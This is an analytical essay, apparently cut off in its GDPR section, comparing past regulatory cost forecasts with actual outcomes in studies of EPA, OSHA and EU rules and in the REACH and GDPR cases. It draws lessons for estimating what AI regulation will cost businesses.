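Checking a forecast's arithmetic can expose an implausible total, but judging its accuracy requires comparing it with the rule's actual cost. Nobody can make that comparison for AI laws yet, because too few of their requirements are in force. Researchers have made it for several dozen older rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety.

### How to compare a forecast with an outcome

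Comparing a cost forecast with its outcome is difficult at every step. The researcher takes the agency's ex ante estimate, finds out what firms spent, subtracts what they would have spent without the rule, and adjusts both figures to the same year's prices.

Forecasts and outcomes often describe different programmes because the rule has changed since the estimate. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the cost of a 1992 programme of vehicle emissions tests by assuming it would cover 56 million vehicles. In 1995 the EPA let states choose looser versions, and by 1999 only four states had started testing.

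Records of actual costs are also scarce. EPA reported that its own case studies lacked comprehensive cost data, and that in several it was hard to separate required pollution spending from other investments made at the same time. Agencies have little reason to check their forecasts, since doing so could embarrass them and would at best show that they did their job competently.

The baseline becomes harder to reconstruct once firms have planned around the rule. Oosterhuis, Monier and colleagues (2006), in *Ex-post estimates of costs to business of EU environmental legislation*, noted that companies had difficulty imagining their business without the EU's packaging law. Some researchers use a comparison group instead. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, describes a study of a US rule against salmonella on egg farms that compared the strain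 spread through eggs with strains spread through poultry meat. The study could not detect any effect of the rule on illness.

Accounting conventions alone can make an accurate forecast look wrong. Oosterhuis and colleagues calculate that €10 million of equipment costs about €1.63 million a year if a firm pays it off over 10 years at 10% interest, but €0.9 million a year over 15 years at 4%. A forecast using the first set of assumptions would look about 80% too high against an outcome calculated using the second, even though the firm bought the same equipment.

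### Total costs and unit costs

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) made the best-known comparison of forecasts with outcomes, in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*. After consulting more than 50 experts, they found only 25 rules with both an agency forecast and a fairly detailed ex post study. Eighteen came from two US federal agencies, EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), four from California and three from other countries. They called a forecast accurate if the outcome fell within the agency's own error range or within 25% of its estimate.

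| What the agency forecast | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Unit cost | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Reduction in pollution or risk | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

The abstract of the earlier version of Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's study reports that six total cost estimates were too low, but the rule-by-rule list contains only two. Six is the number of unit cost estimates that were too low. The journal version, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000), extended the set to 28 rules and found that 14 total cost estimates were too high and three were too low.

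Agencies also appear to overestimate unit cost, which here usually means the cost of removing a unit of pollution, not the cost per firm. But the tendency comes from state and foreign agencies, whose estimates were too high for six of their seven rules. Of the estimates for the 18 federal rules, six were too high, six were too low and six were accurate.

Rules that use economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, were another exception. Agencies overestimated the costs of seven of the eight such rules in the sample. The usual example is the US market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide, where early industry estimates ran as high as $1,500 a ton but permits sold for about $150 in 1999.

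For the federal rules, forecasts of total cost were too high ten times and too low twice, while forecasts of unit cost were too high as often as they were too low. The difference comes from errors in forecasting how much pollution or risk each rule would remove.

### When a low bill means a weak rule

Harrington and colleagues illustrate this with an invented industry of 100 plants. The table below uses their example and adds a row in which half the plants ignore the rule.

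| Outcome | Emissions per plant | Cost per complying plant | Total cost | Reduction | Cost per unit removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 100 → 25 | $200,000 | $20m | 7,500 | $2,667 |
| Plants find a cheaper method | 100 → 25 | $100,000 | $10m | 7,500 | $1,333 |
| Half the plants ignore the rule | 100 → 25 in the other half | $200,000 | $10m | 3,750 | $2,667 |
| Plants were already cleaner than the agency thought | 50 → 25 | $200,000 | $20m | 2,500 | $8,000 |

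In the second and third rows, the forecast cost is twice the actual cost, so no one could tell the two cases apart from a survey of spending. But in one case the public gets all of the promised benefit, at half the forecast cost per unit, and in the other it gets only half of the benefit, at the forecast cost per unit. In the last row, the cost forecast is exactly right, but the rule achieves a third of what the agency promised.

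Several real overestimates resemble the third row. Steelmakers spent far less than OSHA expected on its 1976 coke oven rule, mainly because many did not fully comply. Those that complied paid more per unit than forecast. Under OSHA's lead rule, employers mostly relied on hygiene and protective gear such as respirators instead of cleaning the air. Sixteen years after the forecast, lead exposure still exceeded the legal limit. When EPA banned the pesticide dinoseb, it predicted that peanut growers would lose $70 million in the first year. It then let them use paraquat, which worked better, and they saved about $400,000 a year. Paraquat also harms the environment, which offset some of the ban's benefit.

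Cost forecasts can also be too high because they start from the wrong baseline. OSHA overestimated how much asbestos workers were breathing, so its 1972 rule cost less than forecast, but there was also less exposure to prevent.

The reason for an overestimate therefore matters when adjusting forecasts downward. If the forecast unit cost was too high, the rule was better value than expected, and a stricter one might have been worthwhile. If the forecast quantity was too high, the benefits were also smaller than expected, as in the hypothetical hiring-software rule when most firms already test. Morgenstern's review of nine newer studies, with 34 comparisons, found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits.

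### What later reviews found

In *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) selected 28 peer-reviewed studies from 52 candidates and scored each on its data and methods. The studies cover 13 EPA rules. Two of the three authors work at EPA.

Methods of compliance differed from EPA's expectations for 10 of the 13 rules studied. For example, EPA thought most car plants would install expensive equipment to capture paint fumes, but manufacturers changed the paint instead, often across the whole company. Paper mills complying with a 1998 rule on toxic releases spent 55% less on equipment than forecast.

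There is much less evidence on cost. EPA's forecasts of unit costs were probably too high for at least some firms under four rules and too low under two. The reviewers could judge total cost for only three rules. Two of those forecasts were too high, and the one for the first years of sulphur dioxide trading was about right. The reviewers declined to say whether EPA's forecasts are generally too high or too low. Eleven of the 28 studies are about sulphur dioxide trading, because power plants have to report detailed data.

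Forecasters sometimes expect too much innovation. EPA assumed that ethanol made from grasses and farm waste would become cheap, but producers made less of it than expected. Morgenstern reports that credits under the renewable fuel rule cost up to 1,400% more than EPA's estimate in 2013 and 2014, although speculation probably inflated the price.

The 2006 European study, which the European Commission paid for, took six areas of EU environmental law:

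| Law | Forecast divided by outcome |
|---|---|
| Power station emissions, Germany | 2 |
| Power station emissions, UK | 6 to 10 |
| Industrial permits, Belgian ceramics | about 1.1 for equipment, over 1.2 for running costs |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals, costs to industry | 2.5 (range 1.4 to 125) |
| Vehicle emissions, Netherlands | 2 (range 1.4 to 6) |
| Nitrates from farming | about 2 |
| Packaging waste | inconclusive |

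The British and German rows suggest that a forecast should not simply be divided by two. Britain's state electricity company predicted in 1979 that sulphur controls would raise the cost of generating electricity by 25–30%. The actual rise was 2.5–5%, largely because the industry was privatised and switched to gas, which needs no sulphur filters. Oosterhuis and colleagues could not tell how much of the switch the law caused. In Germany, where power companies did fit the filters, the industry's forecast was about double that of the federal environment agency. The agency had asked the equipment suppliers, and its figure was close to the actual cost. The German ratio of 2 therefore seems to reflect the industry's error.

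Good statistics may also make forecasts more accurate. The Netherlands had collected environmental cost data since 1979, and the total cost forecast for its first national environmental plan was only 13% too high. But the forecasts for individual areas ranged from 110% too high for acid rain to 26% too low for climate measures, so much of the total's accuracy came from errors cancelling out.

### Why an average ratio above one doesn't prove bias

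In *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, Simpson (2011) argued that the usual summary statistics would look much the same if forecasters were unbiased.

The average ratio between forecasts and outcomes can make the same forecasts look too high or too low, depending on which is divided by the other. If forecasts are equally likely to be double the outcome or half of it, the ratios of forecast to outcome are 2 and 0.5. Their average is 1.25, so forecasters appear to overestimate by 25%. But the ratios of outcome to forecast also average 1.25, which makes outcomes appear 25% higher than forecast. If every forecast was €100 million, the outcomes were €50 million or €200 million and the average cost was €125 million, so the forecasts were too low on that measure.

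In Simpson's example, a rule will cost either 50 or 150, with equal probability. The best forecast is 100, which is right on average, yet the average ratio of forecast to outcome is 1⅓. The ratio can't fall below zero when costs turn out high, but it has no upper limit when they turn out close to zero. A single ratio like the 125 in the European table can therefore dominate the average. For example, nine perfect forecasts and one with a ratio of 125 have an average ratio of 13.4.

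Counting how many forecasts were too high has a different weakness, which is that it can make unbiased forecasts look biased. Total cost is a product of uncertain numbers, so a few rules cost far more than average and most cost somewhat less. Simpson shows that if unit cost and coverage are each equally likely to take any value from zero to some maximum, 59% of outcomes fall below the average. A forecaster who always predicted the average would be too high in those cases but correct on average.

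That probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Under the same assumptions and 25% margin, about 61% of the inaccurate forecasts would be too high. Harrington and colleagues found that 14 of 17 were too high in their larger sample, and a split at least that lopsided would occur only about one time in 20. A more uneven spread of costs would make such a split more likely, and the rules they studied are not a random sample. Still, the tendency to overestimate total cost looks real, even if much of it comes from errors in quantity.

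Simpson also proposed a better test, which fits a line through pairs of forecasts and outcomes:

**outcome = a + b × forecast**

Unbiased forecasts should give *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. Simpson got *a* = −0.09 and *b* = 0.95 from 18 pairs, and chance could explain both differences. But given the margin of error, *b* could be anywhere from about 0.77 to 1.13, so the forecasts could still be substantially biased in either direction. Eight of the 18 pairs are themes from the one Dutch plan, and only one is an EPA rule. In the journal version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), Simpson cautioned that failing to find bias in limited and noisy data is not a strong reason to believe there is none. The individual forecasts were poor, with ratios from 0.2 to 11.

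### What would separate bias from noise

The geometric mean, which multiplies n ratios together and takes the nth root, is a fairer average. For 2 and 0.5 it gives 1, because the two errors are equal and opposite. It shows whether forecasts tend to be proportionally too high or too low, while comparing total forecast spending with total actual spending shows whether society paid more than it expected. The two measures can give different answers, so a careful study would report both.

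The sample also has to be much larger. If forecasts typically miss by a factor of two in either direction, the average over 18 rules is uncertain by nearly 40%, and detecting a bias of 20% would take about 58 rules.

Studying more rules won't make the sample more representative if researchers choose rules for being interesting. Rules that use economic incentives are a tiny share of regulation but about a third of the first Harrington sample, partly because data on their results are easier to get. Morgenstern tried to avoid this problem by studying whole classes of rules, but gave up because the data were missing.

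Fraas and colleagues recommend that agencies plan the later study of a rule when they adopt it, and look for chances to compare firms that face the rule at different times. California's privacy rules offer such a chance, because businesses with revenue above $100 million must finish their first cybersecurity audit a year before those just below that line. If the state started recording security spending on both sides of the line now, it could measure the cost of an audit far more accurately than anyone could forecast it. Businesses just below the line may start early, which would make the measured cost too low.

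### Which explanations could apply to AI rules

Innovation is the most common explanation for forecasts that turned out too high. In 1986, no commercial process existed for making the chemical that replaced CFCs in most new American car air conditioners five years later. Within a year of OSHA's 1974 rule on vinyl chloride, a firm was selling a process that stripped the gas out of plastic, and direct costs came to 20–25% of the forecast. In both cases, an industry replaced a material or a machine. An AI rule that requires documentation and human oversight offers fewer chances for this kind of replacement, unless software takes over the staff's work.

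Learning and mass production also make equipment cheaper. Oosterhuis and colleagues cite Dutch studies in which the cost of most environmental technologies fell by 4–10% a year. But purchases account for only €5,500 of the €29,277 that Renda and colleagues estimated for one AI system. If those purchases became 10% cheaper every year for five years, the total would fall by about 8%. The rest is staff time, and wages tend to rise. Staff will get quicker with practice, but Renda and colleagues' totals already allow for that, so reducing them further for learning would count the effect twice.

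Legislators and agencies often soften rules after the cost forecast, and they have already done so with AI. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of 12 EPA rules, all of which became cheaper during drafting, and they suspect that the final estimates often missed late changes. California did recalculate its estimate when it narrowed its privacy rules. Colorado repealed its AI law, and the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems. Changes can also add costs, as when the EU's legislators added duties for general-purpose models whose costs the Commission had never estimated.

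US pollution agencies often deliberately estimate the maximum cost of a rule, because they have to show that a known technology can meet the standard. Firms then use that technology only if nothing cheaper exists. The Commission also called its AI Act figures maximums, but it left out whole categories of cost, so actual costs could be higher.

Harrington and colleagues also suggest that forecasts tend to be too high because businesses complain loudly about low ones and nobody complains about high ones. Forecasts for AI rules face the same pressure, but it doesn't seem to have raised them so far. California's business lobby said the state had drastically underestimated the cost, but the state's next estimate was 64% lower.

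Company-wide compliance is a more promising explanation for forecasts that were too high. Each car maker built one database for all its plants instead of one per plant, which cut administrative costs below EPA's forecast. A developer likewise uses one quality management system for all its products, so estimates made per AI system will probably be too high for developers that sell several.

Of the reasons past forecasts exceeded actual costs, incomplete compliance may be the one that applies most readily to AI regulation. An employer who handed out respirators but left lead in the air spent less than forecast, as would one who adds a token human reviewer to a hiring tool. In both cases, the people the rule was meant to protect get less protection than intended.

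The costs of AI rules will be harder to measure than those of pollution rules. A power station has an invoice for its filter, but hardly any firm records the hours its engineers spend on documentation or its managers spend in meetings about the law. REACH and GDPR, the EU's chemicals and data protection laws, are closer precedents than most of the rules in these reviews, because much of their cost is also paperwork and staff time. If an ex post study of an AI rule misses those hours, an accurate forecast will look too high.

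## REACH: the forecasts for Europe's chemicals law and the bill that followed

REACH, which came into force in 2007, makes companies responsible for assessing the chemicals they sell. A company that makes or imports more than a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), and larger volumes require more safety data. ECHA and national authorities check some of the files and can demand further tests. Companies need a time-limited permit, called an authorisation, for each use of certain very hazardous substances. The EU can also restrict or ban a substance. Companies had to register substances already on the market by 2010 for volumes above 1,000 tonnes a year, by 2013 for those above 100 tonnes and by 2018 for the rest.

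### Forecasts from €2.3 billion to €30 billion

*Is REACH going well?* (Gubbels-van Hal and Pelkmans, 2009) reports that lobby groups, governments and campaigners published 41 impact assessments of REACH. The official forecast is the European Commission's *Extended Impact Assessment* (2003). The consultancy Arthur D. Little made one for BDI, the German industry federation, and Mercer made one for UIC, the French chemical industry's association. Ackerman and Massey made their forecast, *The True Costs of REACH*, for the Nordic Council of Ministers. *Industry predicted the costs of REACH* (2019), an article by ChemSec, which campaigns against hazardous chemicals, gives the estimate by Cefic, the European trade association, and Arthur D. Little's worst case.

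| Forecaster | Sponsor | Method and main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2003 | Itself | Priced tests and paperwork, then modelled how suppliers and customers would react; 1–2% of substances disappear | €2.3 billion in direct costs over 11 years |
| Ackerman and Massey | Nordic Council of Ministers | Priced tests and registrations; indirect costs are 1.5 times direct costs | €3.5 billion in direct costs over 11 years |
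| Cefic | Itself | ChemSec gives only the total | €20–30 billion |
| Mercer, 2003 | UIC | Many substances disappear, which disrupts whole supply chains | Serious losses of output and jobs |
| Arthur D. Little, 2002 | BDI | Studied companies in several supply chains and extrapolated to Germany; firms don't adapt | Worst case: Germany loses 2.35 million jobs and 6.4% of its gross value added |

The job losses in the last row are nearly twice the 1.2 million jobs in the whole EU chemicals industry in 2000, so most of them would have had to occur in industries that buy chemicals.

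Testing made up €1.25 billion of the Commission's €2.3 billion estimate. The estimate also included €500 million for preparing registrations, €300 million for ECHA's fees, €250 million for safety data sheets (which tell customers how to handle a substance) and €100 million for authorisation, and subtracted €100 million for savings on new substances sold in tiny amounts. The Commission separately estimated that companies that use chemicals would face costs of €2.8 billion to €5.2 billion. This range includes registration costs that suppliers pass on, so adding it to the €2.3 billion would count some costs twice.

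The testing estimate depended on quantitative structure-activity relationships (QSARs), computer models that predict a chemical's effects from its molecular structure. The Commission assumed that regulators would accept QSARs in time for many registrations, and warned that costs would rise by €0.9 billion if progress was slow. Bart Witmond, who reviewed 36 of the studies, put the direct cost at €4 billion. According to the environmental news site edie, his estimate differed from the Commission's mainly because the Commission expected QSARs to be available sooner.

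The forecasts were also for different versions of the law. Arthur D. Little worked from the Commission's 2001 White Paper, before there was a draft. The Commission published a draft online in 2003 and announced that October that revisions had cut the direct cost by over €10 billion (European Commission 2003). By the Commission's figures, the earlier draft would therefore have cost more than €12 billion. *Der Streit der Gutachter* (2003), a German journal article, reports that the Commission had also put the indirect costs at €14 billion to €26 billion up to 2020, which is similar to Cefic's €20–30 billion. Cefic probably priced an early version, in which case much of the gap between its forecast and the final official one comes from changes to the text.

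Most of those changes were to the requirements themselves. The Commission exempted polymers, required fewer safety reports and cut the tests for substances below 10 tonnes. But it also counted a saving from wider use of QSARs (computer models that estimate a chemical's properties from its structure), which was a prediction about testing methods.

### What the industry studies assumed

Experts who met at the Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, in February 2003 criticised the Arthur D. Little study mainly for having no baseline, according to the agency's *Methodological problems of assessing the economic impacts of EU chemicals policy*. Even without REACH, they expected companies to replace about a third of the substances in use within ten years and to drop many cheap, low-volume ones as they trimmed their ranges. The study attributed all such losses to the law.

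They also called its approach "entirely static", because it ignored the safer products and new services that companies would develop over the long transition. In its "clouds" scenario, up to 90% of the lost production came from registration and permit delays. The experts thought those delays would almost disappear as authorities and companies gained experience.

The host agency was hardly neutral, since its job is to protect the environment. But the experts also credited the study with useful detail, especially on textiles, and said it had helped show where the plans needed adjusting. They preferred its method of starting with individual companies to a model of the whole economy, but had doubts about extrapolating from those companies to a country.

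The forecasters disagreed most about what happens when a supplier stops selling a substance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Europe's Global REACH*, a paper from a Washington group that opposes most regulation, cites Mercer's argument that the effects spread from one company to the next down the supply chain. Ackerman and Massey calculated that the indirect costs in Arthur D. Little's estimate were 650 times the direct costs, a ratio that Ackerman called "ridiculous", according to edie.

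An example shows why such a high ratio is implausible. Registering a substance in the 10–100 tonne range would cost €83,750 on average, according to Fraunhofer ISI and Ökopol's *Analysis of the costs and benefits of the new EU chemicals policy* (2004). Suppose a supplier earns too little from such a substance to justify the expense, but its customers would lose €1 million without it. The customers could limit their loss to about €84,000 by paying for the registration themselves, either through a higher price or by commissioning the tests.

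This bargain can fail because, as the Commission acknowledged, a supplier may not know how much a substance is worth to its customers, especially if there are many of them, the supply chain is long or companies keep their recipes secret. But such failures would have to be common and very expensive for indirect costs to reach 650 times direct costs.

Fraunhofer ISI and Ökopol interviewed 24 companies for the German environment agency and found another reason why surveys can exaggerate. A maker of surfactants, the active ingredients in detergents, expected not to register 40% of its substances, but thought only 5–10% of those would disappear from the market, because competitors would keep selling the rest. That is 2–4% of its range, fairly close to the Commission's forecast of 1–2%. A forecaster who counted every substance a company planned to drop as lost to the market could overstate the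 losses ten to twenty times.

### What registration cost

The consultancy CSES surveyed companies for the European Commission after each of the first two deadlines. The *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018), published before the third deadline, compares the results with the 2003 forecast. The forecasts below are in 2011 prices, so the original €2.3 billion appears as €2.6 billion.

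| Deadline | Tonnes a year | Forecast in 2003 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Over 1,000 | €1,150 million | €2,100 million (survey) |
| 2013 | 100–1,000 | €580 million | €459 million (survey) |
| 2018 | 10–100 | €581 million | up to €1,136 million (estimated in advance) |
| 2018 | 1–10 | €295 million | €228 million (estimated in advance) |
| All | | about €2,600 million | up to about €3,900 million |

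(The 2013 forecast is the predicted cost per substance, €193,367, multiplied by the 2,998 substances registered.)

Meeting the first deadline cost almost twice as much as forecast. Part of that cost was not a cost to the industry as a whole. A company that lacked test data could buy access to another company's old tests, and the survey counted what the buyer paid but not what the seller received. The Commission's reviewers attributed the overrun to these payments, but elsewhere in the same review they used an estimate that such payments made up about 11% of registration costs. That would be roughly €230 million, about a quarter of the €950 million overrun.

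QSARs probably explain more of the gap. Pelkmans, Schrefler and Gubbels (2013) reported in *The Consequences of REACH for SMEs*, a CEPS study for the European Parliament, that the Commission had expected the models to save €1.3 billion on tests, but that the models had saved almost nothing. The researchers suspected that ECHA's strict conditions for accepting a model were partly responsible. Ackerman and Massey, and also Witmond, had been more cautious about QSARs than the Commission, as had some of the Commission's own staff.

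The groups in which companies share data also cost more to run than expected. Competitors who sold the same substance had to agree on tests, contracts and confidentiality. In C&I's *REACHing for a price tag* (2011), a consultant to the British chemical industry called this a learning curve and predicted lower administrative costs for the next two deadlines. The 2013 figures fit that prediction. The average cost per substance was €153,195, about 21% below the forecast.

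The measured costs of the first two deadlines were €2.6 billion, or €2.3 billion without the payments between companies. The Commission had forecast €1.7 billion, which was 26–35% too low. By contrast, earlier comparisons of forecasts with outcomes found that agencies overestimate total costs more often than they underestimate them.

The European Commission's reviewers described the outcome as "somewhat higher" than forecast and also, generously, as within the forecast's range. Readers could easily conclude that the forecast was accurate, because €2.3 billion is both the 2003 forecast for all three deadlines and the adjusted cost of only two.

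The surveys are imprecise. The estimate for the first deadline ranges from €1.1 billion to €4.1 billion, which just includes the forecast, and the 2013 estimate relies on usable answers from 86 companies. ECHA's accounts are more reliable and also show a cost above the forecast. The agency collected €581 million in fees and charges from 2007 to 2016, nearly twice the €300 million expected for all 11 years, although the total includes payments for other services.

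ChemSec puts the cost of registration over the 11 years at €3 billion, without giving a source. That would leave €0.4 billion to €0.7 billion for the 2018 deadline, less than the €0.9 billion the Commission forecast for it in 2003. All three deadlines together cost €3.2 billion to €3.5 billion if that forecast was right, or €3.7 billion to €4.0 billion if the higher estimate made just before the 2018 deadline was right. ChemSec's figure is therefore probably too low, but its main point, that registration cost far less than Cefic had predicted, still holds.

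ChemSec's chart shows a difference of €22 billion between Cefic's estimate for REACH as a whole and the cost of registration alone. A fairer comparison would also include the costs of authorisation, restrictions and lost products.

Ackerman and Massey's estimate of €3.5 billion (about €4.0 billion in 2011 prices) seems to have been closer to the direct cost than the Commission's forecast or Cefic's. Their sponsor represented governments that mostly favoured the law, so it had an interest in a low figure, but their estimate was not the lowest.

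An industry average is also a poor guide to one company's costs. ChemSec calculates that €3 billion is 0.048% of the industry's sales over the period. BASF, the world's largest chemical company, expected to pay €500 million to €550 million over the 11 years, according to C&I, or about 0.1% of its chemical sales. BASF's expected bill was about a fifth of what the Commission had forecast for all companies in Europe combined.

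### Substances, registrations and animal tests

| | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-registrations by December 2008 | 200,000 | 2,750,000 |
| Substances pre-registered | 30,000 | 146,000 |
| Substances registered by the end of 2018 | 30,000 | 21,601 |

Companies could cheaply pre-register a substance by telling ECHA that they might register it later, which entitled them to the later deadlines. They pre-registered nearly five times as many substances as expected. Gubbels-van Hal and Pelkmans blamed this partly on ambiguous wording. ECHA explained how to read the text only six weeks before the deadline, and to be safe, many companies then pre-registered recycled substances, re-imported substances and ingredients of plastics.

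In 2009 they concluded that the estimate of 30,000 substances had been far too low. That was a reasonable reading of the numbers, but companies never registered most of the 146,000 substances they had listed. Scaling up the cost forecast to match that count would have given nearly €13 billion. Early counts of AI systems could mislead in the same way if companies list doubtful systems because listing is free.

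Registrations covered about 28% fewer substances than expected, which hid part of the error in the forecast cost per substance. The original forecast works out at roughly €87,000 per substance in 2011 prices. If the final bill was €3.2 billion to €4.0 billion, the average for the 21,601 substances was about €150,000 to €185,000, roughly twice the forecast.

The record on animal tests is much thinner. The 2003 assessment included a promise to minimise them, but its discussion of the subject did not forecast a number. By early 2011, companies had proposed around 1,500 animal tests in the first batch of registrations, according to C&I. An animal-welfare coalition estimated that such tests could use up to 890 animals each on average, which would mean about 1.3 million animals if ECHA approved every test.

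Many companies avoided new tests by other means. They used QSARs less than the Commission had expected and "read-across", which fills a gap in the data with results for a similar chemical, more. ECHA did not always accept what they submitted. Between 2009 and 2016 it made 1,907 requests for the most important kinds of missing data. The European Commission's reviewers estimated that meeting these requests would cost about €200 million. They argued that this should count as a registration cost, because the companies should have supplied the data at the start. The survey totals probably do not include it.

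The price of a single test was uncertain too. One survey found that laboratories charged between €25,818 and €74,803 on average for the same kind of study of how a body absorbs and removes a chemical, with large laboratories charging the most. A cancer study in rats could cost €790,000. A forecaster who knew which tests the law would require could still have been wrong about the price of some of them by a factor of nearly three.

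### Small firms

The Commission designed lighter duties for low volumes of chemicals partly to protect small and medium-sized firms, and did not expect REACH to harm their ability to innovate and create jobs. The study for the European Parliament found that many of them struggled. Pelkmans and colleagues completed it in four weeks and interviewed 12 small firms by telephone, so they described the interviews as a reality check and relied on CSES's surveys for most figures.

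Small firms are at a disadvantage because the cost of registering a substance rises much more slowly than the quantity sold. One early estimate, which spread the cost of average tests over ten years of production, was €7 a tonne for a substance sold at 3,000 tonnes a year and €404 a tonne for one sold at 3 tonnes a year.

Buying data has a similar effect. One interviewee sold 300 to 400 tonnes of a product a year and had to pay €40,000 for access to test results on it, or at least €100 per tonne. Companies selling more than 1,000 tonnes paid €60,000, or less than €60 per tonne. The EU reduced ECHA's fees for small firms in 2013, but interviewees said this saved them a few hundred euros on files that cost €100,000 or more.

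Safety data sheets were one cost that the 2003 forecast clearly underestimated for companies of all sizes. It put the cost at €19,844 per substance, but the 2013 survey found an average of €36,358. The median cost per company was €11,899 for smaller firms and €8,016 for large ones, probably because large firms had already learned how to do the work at the first deadline.

The evidence on registration costs is less clear than the 2018 review suggests. The European Commission's reviewers wrote that registering a substance in 2013 cost small firms 5–25% more than large ones. Their table shows small firms paying more in two tonnage bands, by 5% and 8%. In the 100–1,000 tonne band, which was due in 2013, small firms paid 28% less (€63,723 against €88,603).

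After the 2013 deadline, 36% of small firms reported experiencing withdrawals of substances, compared with 25% of large companies. Among firms that withdrew substances themselves, 47% of the small ones and 35% of the large ones gave registration costs as a reason.

Most small firms did not have to register until 2018, after both surveys, and small firms submitted only 13% of the registrations for the first deadline. Pelkmans and colleagues recommended a separate study of small firms before the 2018 deadline. The advance estimate for the 10–100 tonne band was up to twice the original forecast, which suggests that many small firms paid considerably more than the Commission had expected in 2003.

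### Permits, substitutes and lost products

Industry argued from the start that registration would cost it less than lost products, the search for substitutes and investment that went elsewhere combined. The reviews contain few measurements of these other costs.

The Commission forecast that authorisation procedures would cost €100 million. ECHA later found that an application cost a company about €230,000 per use in 2013 and about €120,000 by 2016, as applicants gained experience. If each of the first 60 uses had one applicant, the applications cost roughly €10 million in total, so the forecast looks ample so far. But the forecast covered only the procedures. A company that stops using a substance has to find another, change its production process and perhaps get its customers to approve the result, and nobody has added up those costs.

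ECHA estimated that nine restrictions cost €170 million a year and prevent harm worth more than €380 million. These ex ante estimates come from the files that authorities prepare when they propose a restriction. If the estimates are right, the nine restrictions cost €1.7 billion over ten years, about half as much as all the registrations. Most of this is the cost of switching to substitutes, which is also how the restrictions reduce harm.

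CSES found that nearly a third of companies had been affected by the withdrawal of a substance because of registration costs. This finding and the Commission's forecast that 1–2% of substances would disappear can both be true, because each company uses many substances. If 2% of substances disappear at random, a company that uses 20 substances has a 33% chance of losing at least one.

About 8,400 fewer substances were registered than the Commission expected, but that shortfall doesn't show how many were withdrawn because of REACH. If companies withdrew all of them because of REACH, the loss would be 28% of the market by number, many times the forecast. If the original count of 30,000 was simply too high, the loss could be close to zero. To tell these apart, someone would have had to record which substances were on sale in 2007, why each one that disappeared did so, and which would have disappeared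 anyway.

Prices for customers rose less than the forecast implied. Only about 20% of companies raised prices after the 2013 deadline, and 64% of the small firms in a later consultation said they could not pass on any of the increase in their costs. Chemical companies therefore absorbed most of the cost of registration, which left them less money for other things. In an earlier survey, 63% of firms said they had moved research staff or money from innovation to compliance.

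Companies told the European Commission's reviewers that uncertainty was the biggest cost. ECHA publishes a list of substances that may later need authorisation, and some customers stop buying a substance as soon as it appears there. Pelkmans and colleagues described the risk that a manufacturer could move the last stage of production outside the EU, use the listed substance there and import the finished article. Europe would then lose the jobs without any change to the product. The Commission's reviewers found only anecdotal evidence that companies had moved for such reasons.

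The authorisation files, in which companies must estimate what they would lose if they could not use a substance, give some support to industry's case. ECHA put the total for the first 60 uses at €4.6 billion to €6.4 billion a year, more than companies spent on registration in 11 years. The applicants had a reason to estimate high because they wanted permission, and they did not suffer the losses because they received it. But even if the true figure were a tenth as large, refusing those permits would have cost at least €460 million a year. The indirect cost of REACH therefore depends heavily on how often the EU refuses permits, which no forecaster in 2003 could have known.

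Cefic's *Economic analysis of the impacts of the chemicals strategy for sustainability*, a more recent forecast for proposed changes to EU chemicals law, includes withdrawals, substitutes and reformulated products alongside compliance costs. Including them is reasonable, but most of the numbers will again come from companies' own expectations. The surfactant maker's answers show why a forecaster should ask each company whether its competitors would keep selling the products it plans to drop.

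## GDPR: the forecasts for Europe's data protection law and what was measured later

GDPR replaced a 1995 directive that each EU country had turned into its own national law. It covers almost any organisation that handles information about identifiable people in the EU, including a hairdresser with a customer list. The Commission proposed it in January 2012, legislators adopted it in 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. Many of its duties resemble those in AI laws, such as keeping records, assessing risks and making someone responsible for compliance. Unusually, the Commission forecast that the law would save businesses about €2.3 billion a year.

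### How a new law came to save money

The European Commission's staff used the standard cost model. They had no count of data controllers, the organisations that decide how and why to use personal data. They therefore took the EU's 21 million businesses and assumed that 42% of them, or 8.8 million, bore the costs of data protection law. Then they priced what GDPR would abolish and what it would add. Their inputs give these yearly amounts:

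| Change | Calculation | Effect on yearly costs |
|---|---|---|
| Companies no longer adapt to other countries' laws | 2.9 million adaptations × €5,000, every five years | −€2,911 million |
| Companies no longer notify national authorities of routine data use | 650,000 × €200 | −€130 million |
| Clearer information for the public | 8.8 million × €100, once, spread over five years | +€176 million |
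| Demonstrating compliance | 8.8 million × €200, every three years | +€588 million |
| Reporting data breaches | 1,000 × €20,000 | +€20 million |
| Net | | −€2,257 million |

The annex that contains the calculation instead gives a saving of €1.56 billion a year. The inputs reproduce that figure almost exactly if the €882 million one-off cost of clearer information falls in a single year. The annex therefore mislabels the first-year saving of €1.56 billion as annual, and €2.3 billion is the average over five years.

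Nearly all of the saving comes from the first row. A company with a branch or an agent in another EU country had to follow that country's version of the directive. For each country, the staff counted ten hours of a lawyer's time, ten hours of clerical work and €2,000 of translation. They estimated that 926,000 companies were established in other EU countries, 573,000 of them in at least four.

Those numbers look far too high. They come from a survey in which 21% of retailers sold to consumers in other EU countries, and the staff assumed that half of such companies also had an establishment there. The survey covered only companies with more than ten employees, but the staff applied the result to all companies. More than nine in ten EU businesses are smaller. If none of those small businesses had a foreign establishment, the first row would shrink to roughly €230 million and GDPR would cost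 businesses about €400 million a year. The net saving disappears if the true figure is less than 22% of the first row.

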